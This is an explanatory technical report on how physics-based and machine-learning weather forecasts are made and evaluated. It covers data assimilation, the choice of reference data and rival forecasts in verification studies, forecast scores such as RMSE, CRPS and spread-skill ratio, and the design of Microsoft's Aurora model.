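# Human oversight of AI weather forecasts: validation, interpretation and combination with physics-based models

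## How weather forecasts are made, by physics and by machine learning

A weather forecast estimates the future state of the atmosphere at stated places and times. For about sixty years, weather services have made forecasts mainly by computer simulation. A program starts from the present state of the atmosphere and solves equations of motion, heat and moisture to compute the next state. Meteorologists call this method numerical weather prediction and the program a physics-based model. The Met Office, the British weather service, produced its first operational forecast of this kind on 2 November 1965, according to its *History of numerical weather prediction*.

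A second method, which has spread quickly since 2022, uses a neural network trained on decades of past weather data to predict the next state of the atmosphere without solving those equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that supplies global forecasts to national weather services, launched its first operational learned model in February 2025, according to ECMWF's *Modelling and Prediction*. Both kinds of model are one step in a process that begins with measurements and ends with a forecaster deciding whether to issue a warning. Anyone who checks a learned model needs to know the whole process, because a bad forecast can start at any step.

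### From observations to the analysis

*From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes around 60 million quality-controlled ones available to its forecasting system. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments. Satellites record radiation at many wavelengths, and software can infer temperature and humidity from it because each gas absorbs and emits radiation in its own pattern. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply far fewer observations, but their direct measurements help to calibrate the satellite instruments and identify biases in the satellite data.

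Observations leave large gaps over oceans, in remote regions and high in the atmosphere. Data assimilation fills them by merging the observations with a short physics-based forecast that started a few hours earlier. ECMWF's *Data assimilation* uses the usual terms "background" for the short forecast and "analysis" for the updated estimate.

Suppose, for example, that the background temperature at one place is 10 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 13 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each value by the inverse of its squared error (1/4 against 1), which gives 12.4 °C. A real system does this for the whole globe at once, and an observation in one place also shifts the estimates for nearby places. Where there are no observations nearby, the analysis stays close to the background.

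ECMWF has used a method called 4D-Var since 1997. In *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF*, ECMWF describes it as the search for the state x that minimises a penalty, whose most important terms are

J(x) = J_b(x) + J_o(x)

J_b grows as x departs from the background, and J_o grows as the model trajectory starting from x departs from the observations made during a 12-hour window. To compute J_o, the method runs the physics-based model forward through the window and compares it with each observation at the time it was made. This keeps the analysis consistent with the model's dynamics. It also takes a lot of computation, so most of the search uses a simplified, coarser version of the model.

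The same procedure, applied to old observations, produces a reconstruction of past weather called a reanalysis. Most developers of learned models train them on ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis that covers decades. ERA5 uses one fixed model version throughout, so the record does not jump each time ECMWF improves its software.

### How a physics-based model steps forward

ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), represents the atmosphere as columns of air about 9 km apart. ESiWACE, a European project on weather and climate computing, counts 6,599,680 columns at this resolution, each with 137 levels, for a total of about 900 million grid points. Each point has its own values for wind, temperature and humidity.

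ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) sets out the equations that change these values: two for the horizontal wind, one for temperature, one for moisture and one for the conservation of mass. The moisture equation is the shortest:

∂q/∂t + A(q) = P_q + K_q

Here q is specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air, and ∂q/∂t is its rate of change at a fixed point. A(q) is transport by the wind. P_q is the contribution of physical processes that the grid cannot represent, such as condensation in small clouds, and K_q is a smoothing term. The wind equations have the same form, with extra terms for pressure differences and the Earth's rotation.

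In each time step, the program traces the air at every grid point back to where it was at the start of the step and carries its properties forward. It then adds the effects of the other terms and stores the new values as the starting point for the next step. One step covers a few minutes of weather, according to the Met Office's *Using a computer model to make a forecast*, so a ten-day forecast takes thousands of them. The first British experiment, in 1952, used a grid of 12 by 8 points 260 km apart and a step of one hour.

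Much of the model's approximation is in the term P. A thunderstorm updraught can be narrower than the gap between two columns, so the grid cannot resolve it directly. ECMWF's *Atmospheric physics* lists radiation, convection, clouds, turbulent mixing and the drag of small hills and waves among the processes with this problem. The model estimates their combined effect from the grid values, using statistical methods and simplified physics, which meteorologists call parametrisation. Parametrisation can produce recognisable errors. In its May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF (2026) revised the scheme for convection and clouds, partly to reduce heavy rain that stayed in one place in the forecasts when it should have moved from sea to land.

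### Why services run many forecasts at once

Even a perfect model would make forecast errors, because the analysis it starts from always contains errors. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small difference in the initial state can lead to very different weather several days later. How fast the difference grows depends on the situation. A settled high-pressure system may be predictable for a week, while the path of a developing storm is uncertain after three days.

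Weather services deal with this by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period. ECMWF began doing so operationally in 1992, and its IFS ensemble now has 51 members. The control member starts from the best available analysis, and the other 50 start from slightly altered states and run with slightly altered model physics. If 20 of those 50 predict a gale on a stretch of coast, the raw forecast probability of a gale there is 40 percent. Checking whether gales occur on 40 percent of such occasions requires a long record of past forecasts.

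A deterministic forecast gives one value for each place and time. ECMWF's was HRES, its single high-resolution forecast, and many published tests compare learned models against it. HRES became identical to the ensemble control, and ECMWF's *Description of the upgrade* explains that the HRES data stream was then renamed as the control.

### How a learned model is trained and run

Most learned weather models share one basic design, which Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write as

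x(t + Δt) = NN_θ(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the global atmosphere at time t, NN is a neural network, and θ represents the network's adjustable parameters, which usually number in the millions. The time step Δt is often 6 to 24 hours, compared with a few minutes in a physics-based model.

Developers train the network on pairs of atmospheric states six hours apart. For example, the input might be the ERA5 fields for midnight on a day in 1990, and the correct answer the fields for 6 a.m. Forty years of data at six-hour intervals give about 58,000 such pairs. The network predicts the 6 a.m. state, and a loss function measures the error as a single number, often the mean absolute or mean squared difference over all variables and grid points. An optimisation routine then changes θ slightly to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats. ECMWF ran 300,000 such updates on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022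 to train the current ensemble version of its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

To make a forecast, a service feeds today's analysis into the trained network, which predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. The service then feeds that prediction back in, and after 40 rounds the forecast reaches ten days. From the second round on, the network works from its own output, including its errors. Training is slow and costly but happens once, and each forecast is quick. *GraphCast* (2022) reports producing a global ten-day forecast at 0.25° resolution, or about 28 km at the equator, in under one minute.

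The choice of Δt therefore matters a good deal. Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, consists of four networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. It usually takes as many 24-hour steps as possible and uses the shorter ones only for the hours in between. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the networks separately and found that forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. One explanation is that the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps and so accumulates more error. The researchers instead propose that coarse training data leave out the fast, small-scale motions in which errors grow quickest. The Pangu-Weather result fits both explanations. Their stronger evidence comes from a simplified chaotic system, where large-scale errors grew about eight times more slowly in a network trained on coarse data than in one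 trained on all scales. They also attribute the same networks' lack of a realistic butterfly effect to the missing motions.

The loss function also decides what sort of answer comes out. Training on squared error rewards the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes still possible given the starting state. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, that average is a weak, smeared storm in the middle. Four of the best-known models give one deterministic forecast per run:

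- GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, passes information between points on a mesh that covers the globe.
- Pangu-Weather combines the four networks just described.
- FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, uses three networks in turn, each tuned to a different stretch of a 15-day forecast.
- Aurora, from Microsoft, had its first training on more than a million hours of varied atmospheric data, and its developers then adapted it to particular tasks.

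Other models produce ensembles. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, turns random noise step by step into a plausible next state, so each run gives a different member. Popular Science's *Weather forecasting improves with AI, but we still need humans* puts the usual number of members at 50 or more. WeatherNext 2, a later Google model, adds noise to the network itself, and each new draw of noise gives another member.

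### What learned models still take from physics

A learned model trained on ERA5 still depends on physics-based simulation. ERA5 is produced by data assimilation using a physics-based model, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out has a resolution of about 31 km and parametrises everything smaller. Over a stretch of ocean with few observations, the ERA5 values that the learned model is trained to predict are largely a short physics-based forecast. A network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would also reproduce its errors, and scoring it against ERA5 would not reveal them.

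The second dependence is daily, because most learned models start each forecast from a physics-based analysis. ECMWF says the ensemble version of AIFS that went into service on 12 May 2026 was trained on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational analyses, without observations, and takes its starting state from the IFS control. ECMWF upgraded the IFS on the same day. It had little choice about the timing, because the previous AIFS ensemble made worse forecasts when started from the new IFS version's analyses. That ensemble had adapted to the characteristics of one particular analysis. Before either system could change, staff had to train the new AIFS version further on trial analyses from the upgraded IFS. A weather service that runs a learned model on someone else's analysis carries the same risk, and it may not hear of a change in time to retrain.

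Some researchers are trying to remove both dependences. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (2024) describes a network that predicts future observations from past ones, with no physics-based model, analysis or reanalysis at any stage. The researchers called their results very preliminary and declined to speculate about longer lead times. ECMWF's GraphDOP follows the same principle. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) presents ObsCast, a regional system that learns first to build gridded fields from scattered station reports and then to predict how they change. Its developers report state-of-the-art results, but only for short-range forecasts over a limited area.

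A model that runs on observations alone may still have been trained on a reanalysis, so a claim that a system is "end-to-end" should prompt a question about its training data. For global forecasts, the hard part has been estimating the atmosphere's starting state. According to *FuXiWeather2* (2026), the analyses of earlier neural systems had errors about as large as those of a 36-hour operational forecast. FuXiWeather2's developers report that its analyses beat those of the main American global system on nearly all variables, and beat ERA5 and HRES near the surface. End-to-end models have also lacked estimates of their own uncertainty, which *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) aims to provide.

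### From model output to warning, and where a person can step in

Before raw model output becomes a public forecast, post-processing corrects it using statistics of past errors. For example, if a model has run two degrees too warm at a valley station on clear winter nights, the correction subtracts two degrees. National weather services then add local observations and knowledge of their region. A forecaster weighs the output of one or more models, called guidance, then writes the forecast and decides on warnings.

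People can intervene well before that last stage, starting with the observations. ECMWF staff monitor incoming data, work with space agencies to identify faulty instruments, and measure how much a type of observation improves forecasts by running them with and without it. Specialists can also check the analysis. A large difference between the background and the analysis indicates a bad observation or a bad short forecast, and a specialist can find out which. The same check works for learned models that start from this analysis. A network that predicts future observations directly from past ones produces no analysis to inspect.

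The two methods differ most inside the model. If a physics-based model predicts too much rain in one place, a developer can examine the convection scheme by itself, change it and rerun the case. A neural network has no separate term for convection. Its developers can change the training data, the loss function or the design and retrain it, or they can withdraw it, but they cannot correct one process by itself. More of the checking therefore has to happen before release. Before the May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF gave users test data from the new AIFS, and it has published scorecards that compare the model's performance from old and new IFS starting states.

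Nobody adjusts a run between steps once it has begun. The forecaster can compare the result with other models, the spread of the ensemble and the latest observations. *Numerical weather and wave forecasts*, a page by Vegagerðin, the Icelandic road and coastal administration, gives the practical reason why the forecaster's judgment takes priority over the model's output. Numerical forecasts usually arrive every 6 or 12 hours, while the forecaster keeps watch continuously and issues amendments and warnings as needed. The agency tells its users to check any model output against the official forecast. A learned model that runs in a minute could shorten the interval, but only to the extent that new analyses are available, and a ship's report that arrives after the run has started can still justify overruling the model's forecast.

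## Choosing the reference data and the rival forecast

A forecast score measures how far a forecast was from a reference, the data that the evaluator treats as the truth. An average error of 1.2 degrees means little by itself, so evaluators compare it with the error of a rival forecast, usually a physics-based one from ECMWF. Before computing either error, they have to choose the reference, the rival, the data from which each forecast starts, the grid and the test years. For temperature, the choice of reference alone can change which forecast scores better. In two preprints from October 2026, some learned models scored better than ECMWF's ensemble when evaluated against one ECMWF dataset and worse when evaluated against another.

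### What can count as the truth

Most published tests use one of two gridded products. The first, ERA5, has a long, consistent record, so evaluators can also use it to work out what used to be normal or extreme at a place. Its weakness is that it uses an old version of ECMWF's model, with a grid of about 31 km.

The other product is HRES-fc0, the hour-zero field of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. In 2022 it came from a much newer model version than ERA5, used more observations and had a grid of about 9 km. For these reasons, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) consider it the more reliable of the two in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. (One passage of their preprint swaps the two grid spacings, but their appendix gives them correctly, as do Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond the record*.) But HRES-fc0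 changes with every model upgrade and has no long, consistent history, so anyone checking whether an HRES-fc0 temperature broke a record has to take the old record from ERA5.

Both products are partly forecasts, so they can contain the forecast model's errors. If a physics-based model runs one degree too cold over a stretch of ocean with no observations, its analysis there will also be about one degree too cold. The model's forecast will look nearly perfect when scored against that analysis, while a rival forecast of the true temperature will appear about one degree too warm. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) warn against this "own analysis" evaluation in *WP-MIP*. Wahl (2026) points out in *Observation-based verification of AI weather prediction models* that learned models can benefit from it too, because developers train them to replicate the analysis.

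Checking a forecast against a second analysis does not expose errors that both analyses contain. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, found mornings when GraphCast's six-hour forecasts were up to 5 degrees colder than ERA5 across some 1,000 km of the Ethiopian Highlands. The error was in ERA5, whose temperature jumped abruptly on those days, while ECMWF's own short forecast agreed with GraphCast and temperatures higher up showed no matching change. The cause was station reports made at a different hour from the short forecast they were supposed to correct. Quality control usually rejected these reports but sometimes let them through. The false warmth appears at 06 UTC on 7.2 percent of dates in 2014–16, and on 0.5 to 8 percent in the four earlier years sampled. ECMWF's operational analysis has the same error.

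### How far ERA5 and HRES-fc0 disagree

Wessel and colleagues counted cases of record heat over land in 2022, which they defined as temperatures above any in ERA5 for 1979–2017 at the same place, month and hour of day. ERA5 has 622,799 such cases and HRES-fc0 has 795,818. Only 317,268 appear in both, about half of ERA5's total and 40 percent of HRES-fc0's. Many of the unmatched cases lie close together in time and space, so the two datasets often show the same heatwave but differ on exactly where and when it broke records. They agree better on milder heat, as 65 percent of the ERA5 values above the 90th percentile are also above it in HRES-fc0.

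Much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between the products rather than from the weather of 2022. HRES-fc0 gives lower temperatures than ERA5 in South Asia, East Asia and much of the tropics, and higher ones in parts of the Arctic. It also resolves mountains that ERA5 smooths out. These offsets make records taken from ERA5 easier or harder to break in HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan is clear in ERA5 but weak in HRES-fc0.

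Even the direction of the disagreement depends on how one counts. Both preprints cover land in 2022, but they disagree about which product has more heat records:

| | Wessel and colleagues | Van Velthoven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.25° | 1.5° |
| Historical period | 1979–2017 | 1979–2021 |
| Value to beat | highest for that month and hour | highest for that month, at 00 or 12 UTC |
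| Records in ERA5 | 622,799 | 5,129 |
| Records in HRES-fc0 | 795,818 | 3,514 |

The coarser grid probably explains part of the reversal. Many of the extra records in HRES-fc0 are in mountains and along coasts, and averaging over a 1.5° cell, about 170 km wide at the equator, smooths out such local detail.

### What the reference does to the ranking

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles against the IFS ensemble. Three of them, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast), were trained only on ERA5 and start their forecasts from it. The fourth, WeatherNext 2, had a final round of training on HRES-fc0 and starts its forecasts from that. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between a forecast distribution and what happened, so a lower score is better.

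When scored against ERA5, WeatherNext 2 and the three ERA5-trained ensembles all had a lower temperature CRPS than the IFS ensemble. When scored against HRES-fc0 at a lead time of 48 hours, the three ERA5-trained ensembles had a CRPS 43 to 61 percent higher than the IFS ensemble's, while WeatherNext 2's was 31 percent lower. This is consistent with models scoring best against the data they were trained on. But WeatherNext 2 and the ERA5-trained ensembles also start their forecasts from different data, so the test cannot separate the effect of training data from the effect of starting data.

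Wessel and colleagues saw a similar reversal for record heat. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, clearly beat the IFS ensemble when scored against HRES-fc0. Against ERA5, most of that lead disappeared, and at 00 UTC the IFS ensemble gave better probabilities of a record. Most of the loss came from records that exist only in HRES-fc0. The learned models had given these a higher probability than the IFS ensemble did, which counted as hits against HRES-fc0 but false alarms against ERA5. An earlier GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, beat the IFS ensemble against ERA5 but came last against HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that temperature rankings of deterministic forecasts for 2020 can also reverse when the reference changes.

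Many studies score each model against its own product, using ERA5 for the models trained on it and HRES-fc0 for the IFS, so that neither side is penalized for lasting differences between the products. But a gap between the scores may then come from the difference in references. It is safer to score every model against one reference, then repeat the whole comparison with the other. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should publish both versions.

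### Stations as a tie-breaker

Readings from weather stations can help settle such a conflict. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations from HadISD, a quality-controlled archive of station reports. Neither learned model trained directly on these readings, but ERA5 and HRES-fc0 both assimilate them, so they are only partly independent. The models ranked the same at the stations as against HRES-fc0, but the margin was smaller. For record heat at 72 hours, WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS ensemble on the Brier score, which measures error in the forecast probability of an event, by 24 percent against HRES-fc0 and by 10 percent at the stations. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the station test used each station's own past records.

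The researchers also corrected the scores statistically, treating the disagreement between ERA5 and HRES-fc0 as random misclassification. After the correction, the learned models led under either reference. But the correction assumes the same error rates at all grid cells in a given month, and the offsets between the products vary by region, so the station result is better evidence.

Station data have limits too. A thermometer measures one spot, while a forecast value represents the average over a grid cell, and in mountains the two can differ greatly. Station temperatures also need correcting for height, which ERA5's procedure does at 4.5 degrees per kilometre. A station 400 m below the model's smoothed terrain therefore needs an adjustment of 1.8 degrees, which can easily exceed the difference between two competing models.

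Station coverage is also uneven. ERA5 typically has 20 to 30 surface observations for the affected part of Ethiopia, an area of about 700 by 700 km, so a plain average over all stations mostly reflects performance in better-observed regions. Wessel and colleagues dropped stations more than 30 km from the nearest land cell, which removed some coasts and islands. Surface observations also can't be used to check winds and temperatures higher in the atmosphere. In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) want benchmarks to include actual observations, but they caution that interpreting observations properly takes expertise that many machine-learning researchers lack.

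### The rival forecast

HRES is the wrong rival for a deterministic learned model in most tests. A model trained on squared error predicts the conditional mean, whereas HRES gives one possible course of the weather. Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing the two confuses the type of forecast with its quality. The IFS ensemble mean is a closer match because it also estimates the conditional mean. HRES does have the advantages of being one physically consistent run at high resolution and of making new results easy to compare with the many published tests that used it.

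Evaluators should compare a learned ensemble with the IFS ensemble. The two usually have different numbers of members (50 for the IFS in 2022, 64 for WeatherNext 2), so evaluators can use "fair" versions of the scores, which remove the effect of ensemble size.

The rival forecast can also be either the raw IFS ensemble or a post-processed one. The raw ensemble is easier to beat on surface temperature because its members lie too close together. Wessel and colleagues corrected it with a common method called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). For each grid cell and lead time, they used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to learn how to shift the ensemble mean and rescale its spread, then applied the result to 2022. At 72 hours, with HRES-fc0 as the reference, CRPS was lower than the raw ensemble's by 14 percent for EMOS, 17 percent for WeatherGen and 25 percent for WeatherNext 2. Comparing WeatherGen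 only with the raw ensemble would hide the fact that a simple correction of the older system nearly matches its gain, although both learned models kept a clear lead over EMOS for extreme heat.

The correction also shows how much a system can gain by adapting to a reference. When the researchers fitted EMOS to ERA5 and scored everything against ERA5, the corrected IFS ensemble beat both operational learned models on CRPS. The corrected ensemble did no better than the raw one when they fitted EMOS to HRES-fc0 instead and still scored against ERA5. If a learned model was trained on the reference, its rival should have a correction fitted to the same reference. Even EMOS only approximates operational practice, where services blend several models and forecasters add their own judgment.

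The version of the rival forecast also matters. ECMWF has increased the resolution of its ensemble since 2022, so an AI model that beat the 2022 version may not beat the current one.

### Starting conditions, grid and test years

Starting a learned model's forecasts from ERA5 gives it an advantage unrelated to the model's quality. ERA5's 12-hour observation windows run from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., so its estimate for midnight draws on observations from the following nine hours, which nobody forecasting at midnight could have. Starting all the models from the same operational analysis removes this advantage and isolates the quality of the models. It is also useful to start each model from its own centre's analysis, which tests the complete system that a service would run.

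Any point-by-point comparison needs a common grid, and the grid's spacing determines which errors count. A 0.25° grid keeps much of the local detail that matters for extremes. A 1.5° grid allows coarser models to be included and makes the data easier to handle, but it removes local peaks, so a high-resolution rival gets no credit for predicting them.

The wrong test year can invalidate a comparison. If a model was trained on data from that year, its score no longer indicates how well it will forecast new weather. Checking the last year of the main training run is not enough to rule this out, because developers often fine-tune the model on more recent data afterwards. Many learned models were trained on data through 2022 and then fine-tuned in this way, so McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues chose 2024 for their test.

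Overlap can also be partial. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecast archive was trained on data through 2021, so a "record" relative to 1979–2017 may be no hotter than an event in the 2018–2021 training data. Overlap is harmless only when the test isn't meant to show how the model handles conditions outside its training data. Christensen and colleagues used years from GraphCast's training period because they wanted to know how well it had learned to reproduce ERA5.

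Avoiding overlap leaves few years to test on. Bröcker and colleagues note that evaluations so far cover one or a few years at best, which is short compared with slow changes in the atmosphere. They recommend resampling methods to estimate how much of a result is due to chance. Neighbouring grid cells on consecutive days often belong to the same heatwave, so hundreds of thousands of cases may come from a modest number of independent events.

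### The WMO comparison

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, is trying to standardise these choices through its Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP), which began in late 2024. According to ECMWF, one reason for the project was doubt about learned models in regions with sparse observations. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports that more than 200 specialists met in October 2025 to discuss how to evaluate such models before they enter service. The plan that followed emphasises Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions, which global studies often neglect.

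The protocol consists of 122 ten-day forecasts, started every third day through 2024 so that consecutive cases do not just repeat the same weather. Centres submit one set of forecasts started from their own analyses and another started from ECMWF's, all on a 0.25° grid. The archive also holds analyses from five centres (ECMWF and one each in Canada, the United States, Britain and Russia), so an evaluator can check whether a model beats its rivals only when scored against its own centre's analysis. By July 2026 the archive contained 42 sets of forecasts, and 11 institutions had contributed.

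McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues published the first results, which they call preliminary, in a preprint. The learned models made highly accurate ten-day forecasts but smoothed the weather in unphysical ways. Hybrid systems, which steer a physics-based model towards a learned model's large-scale forecast, benefited from both components. The researchers warn that squared-error scores may overstate the skill of models trained to minimise squared error. WMO planned to publish further results in an American Meteorological Society collection from June 2026.

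The project leaves out ensembles to save storage, so its results cannot settle the disputes over WeatherNext 2 and its competitors. Its 2024 test data will also become less useful over time, since a model trained on that year cannot be fairly tested on it.

Bröcker and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop at the University of Reading in June 2024, write that any standard test dataset makes comparisons fair but also encourages developers to tune their models to it. They leave open how to keep comparisons fair while avoiding this tuning. Suppliers also have an incentive to pick the variables, measures and periods that suit their model. Some faults, such as rain over a desert, are usually found only when a skilled person looks at the maps. The researchers suggest independent reports on individual models, similar to consumer tests, possibly with professional societies checking both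 public and commercial systems.

### Checklist before scoring

- List every year that each model trained on, including fine-tuning, and test on later years. Fit any post-processing on separate years too.
- Write down which product each model learned from and which one it starts from.
- Score all models against the same reference, then repeat with a second analysis, preferably from another centre.
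- Add station observations where they exist, matched for time and height, and state which regions they leave out.
- Match the rival to the type of forecast: ensemble against ensemble, conditional mean against ensemble mean. Include a post-processed rival and give its version.
- For records, name the dataset that sets the old record, the one that decides whether it fell and the one that measures the error.
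- Look at maps of the largest errors before blaming the forecast, because the reference may be wrong.

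## Scoring everyday skill, with Aurora as the worked case

After choosing the reference and the rival forecast, an evaluator must reduce thousands of forecast maps to a few numbers. Evaluators mostly use four scores: root-mean-square error, anomaly correlation, CRPS and the spread-skill ratio. All four describe average performance over mostly ordinary weather, and each misses some aspect of forecast quality. Microsoft's Aurora is a useful worked case because its best-known result, that it beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast on 92 percent of targets, comes from counting such scores.

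### Root-mean-square error and anomaly correlation

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a forecast's errors:

RMSE = √( Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ )

Here fᵢ is the forecast at grid point i and oᵢ is the reference value there. The weight wᵢ is usually the cosine of the latitude, because points on a regular latitude-longitude grid are closer together near the poles. RMSE has the same unit as the variable, and a lower value is better.

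RMSE squares each error before averaging, which gives large errors extra weight. Suppose one temperature forecast is wrong by 2 degrees at each of four stations, and another is perfect at three stations and wrong by 4 degrees at the fourth. Both have an RMSE of 2 degrees, although the second forecast's average absolute error is 1 degree, half that of the first.

The order of averaging also matters. If the RMSE is 1 degree on one day and 3 degrees on the next, averaging the two gives 2 degrees, while pooling the squared errors before taking the root gives 2.24. Both conventions are legitimate, but an evaluator can't compare figures from one with figures from the other.

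The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures whether the forecast puts the unusual weather in the right places:

ACC = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − cᵢ)(oᵢ − cᵢ) / √( Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − cᵢ)² · Σ wᵢ (oᵢ − cᵢ)² )

The new term, cᵢ, is the normal value for that place and date. The ACC subtracts it because otherwise any forecast that made the tropics warmer than the poles would correlate well with reality. A perfect forecast has an ACC of 1, and one with no relation to the actual anomalies scores about 0.

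ACC measures how well a forecast matches the pattern of anomalies, but not their size. If one place is 4 degrees above normal and two others are 2 degrees below, a forecast of 2 above for the first and 1 below for the others has a perfect ACC of 1, even though it predicts only half of each anomaly. Its RMSE is 1.4 degrees, so reporting both scores reveals the error.

### Why squared error rewards smooth forecasts

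Suppose a low-pressure system 20 hPa deep is equally likely to be at A or B tomorrow, and its location cannot be predicted from today's data. A forecaster who puts the whole low at A will be right half of the time. The other half of the time, the low is at B, so the forecast is wrong by 20 hPa at both places and the summed squared error is 400 + 400 = 800. The expected summed squared error is therefore 400.

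A forecast of a 10 hPa low at both places is always wrong by 10 hPa at each, so its summed squared error is always 200. It scores twice as well, even though it shows two weak lows that will not occur instead of the one deep low that certainly will.

The reason is general. For an uncertain outcome Y and a single forecast value f,

E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − f)²

The first term is the variance of the outcome, which the forecaster cannot change. The second term is zero only when f equals the conditional mean, E[Y], so training a network on squared error teaches it to predict that mean. More outcomes remain possible at longer lead times, which makes their average smoother.

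The formula also implies that a forecast drawn at random from exactly the right distribution has an expected squared error of twice that distribution's variance. Its RMSE is therefore √2 times that of the conditional mean, or 41 percent higher, even though no single forecast could look more like real weather. This is the main reason to compare a smooth learned model with the IFS ensemble mean instead of HRES.

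Changing the score does not remove the incentive. If normal conditions mean no low at either place, the forecast of a low at A in the example has an ACC of 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. The two weak lows always score 0.71, because ACC does not penalise their weakness. Absolute error, which many developers use for training, favours the median outcome. If the low were equally likely to be at any of three places, the median forecast for each place would be no low.

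### Scoring an ensemble

An ensemble can show both possibilities at full depth. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives it credit for that:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and y is the outcome. The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between members, and it is subtracted, so spread offsets part of the first term. An ensemble gets the best expected score when its distribution matches the true one, and adding spread beyond that makes the score worse. For a deterministic forecast the second term is zero and CRPS is the absolute error, so evaluators can score single forecasts and ensembles on the same scale.

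For the uncertain low, a large ensemble might have half of its members with a 20 hPa low at A and half with one at B. The expected scores are:

| Forecast | Summed squared error | ACC | CRPS at each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hPa low at A | 400 | 0.50 | 10 hPa |
| 10 hPa low at both places | 200 | 0.71 | 10 hPa |
| Ensemble (squared error and ACC use its mean) | 200 | 0.71 | 5 hPa |

CRPS also misses some faults, because evaluators normally compute it separately at each point. Suppose a faulty ensemble drew the weather at A and at B independently. A quarter of its members would have two deep lows and another quarter would have none, both of which are impossible here. Each place would still have a low in half of the members, so the CRPS would not change. To find this kind of fault, evaluators have to look at individual members as whole maps.

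The spread-skill ratio tests whether an ensemble's members differ by as much as they should:

SSR = √( ((M + 1)/M) · mean ensemble variance ) / RMSE of the ensemble mean

M is the number of members, and the variance uses M − 1 in its denominator. A ratio of 1 means that spread and error agree on average. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident, with its members too close together. Ensembles built from several models, each trained on squared error, tend to have this fault because every member is already an average. The factor (M + 1)/M corrects for ensemble size. It raises the ratio by 1 percent with 50 members and by 6 percent with 8, so evaluators of small ensembles should include it.

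An ensemble can have a ratio of 1 and still be poor. A forecast that gives the full range of past July weather for every day in July would have a ratio close to 1 and be nearly useless. Averaging can also hide faults. If the spread is always 2 degrees while the error is 1 degree on calm days and 2.6 on equally many stormy days, the overall ratio is about 1, but the ensemble is overconfident on the stormy days, when people need a warning. When the spread varies, evaluators can catch some hidden faults by sorting forecasts by spread and computing the ratio for each group.

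### How Aurora works

*A foundation model for the Earth system* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2025) describes Aurora as a foundation model, meaning a general network that developers adapt to several tasks. Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters, according to Microsoft's *Aurora Forecasting*.

*Xaurora* (2026) summarises the network's three parts. An encoder converts the three-dimensional atmospheric fields into a common internal grid. A Swin Transformer then steps this internal state forward in time. It compares each patch of the grid with its neighbours inside a small window and shifts the windows between layers, so information can spread across the globe. A decoder turns the result back into winds, temperatures and other physical quantities.

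*MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of learned models during the South Asian monsoon, lists the data used in Aurora's first round of training, called pretraining: reanalyses (including ERA5), operational forecasts from ECMWF and the American weather service, climate simulations and air pollution data. Physics-based systems produced nearly all of this data. According to Nature Asia's press release, *環境:AI モデルが既存の地球システム予測を上回る* (2025), the experiments needed to train Aurora took four to eight weeks, and the researchers note that this was possible only because of data accumulated from traditional methods.

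The second round, fine-tuning, has two stages. Developers first train the network further on short forecasts from the dataset that matters for the task. They then train it on long forecasts, in which it uses its own output as input. For this second stage they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the existing weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A full correction to a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, for example, would hold a million numbers. LoRA might instead learn a 1,000 by 8 table and an 8 by 1,000 table, which together hold 16,000 numbers and multiply to give a correction of the full size.

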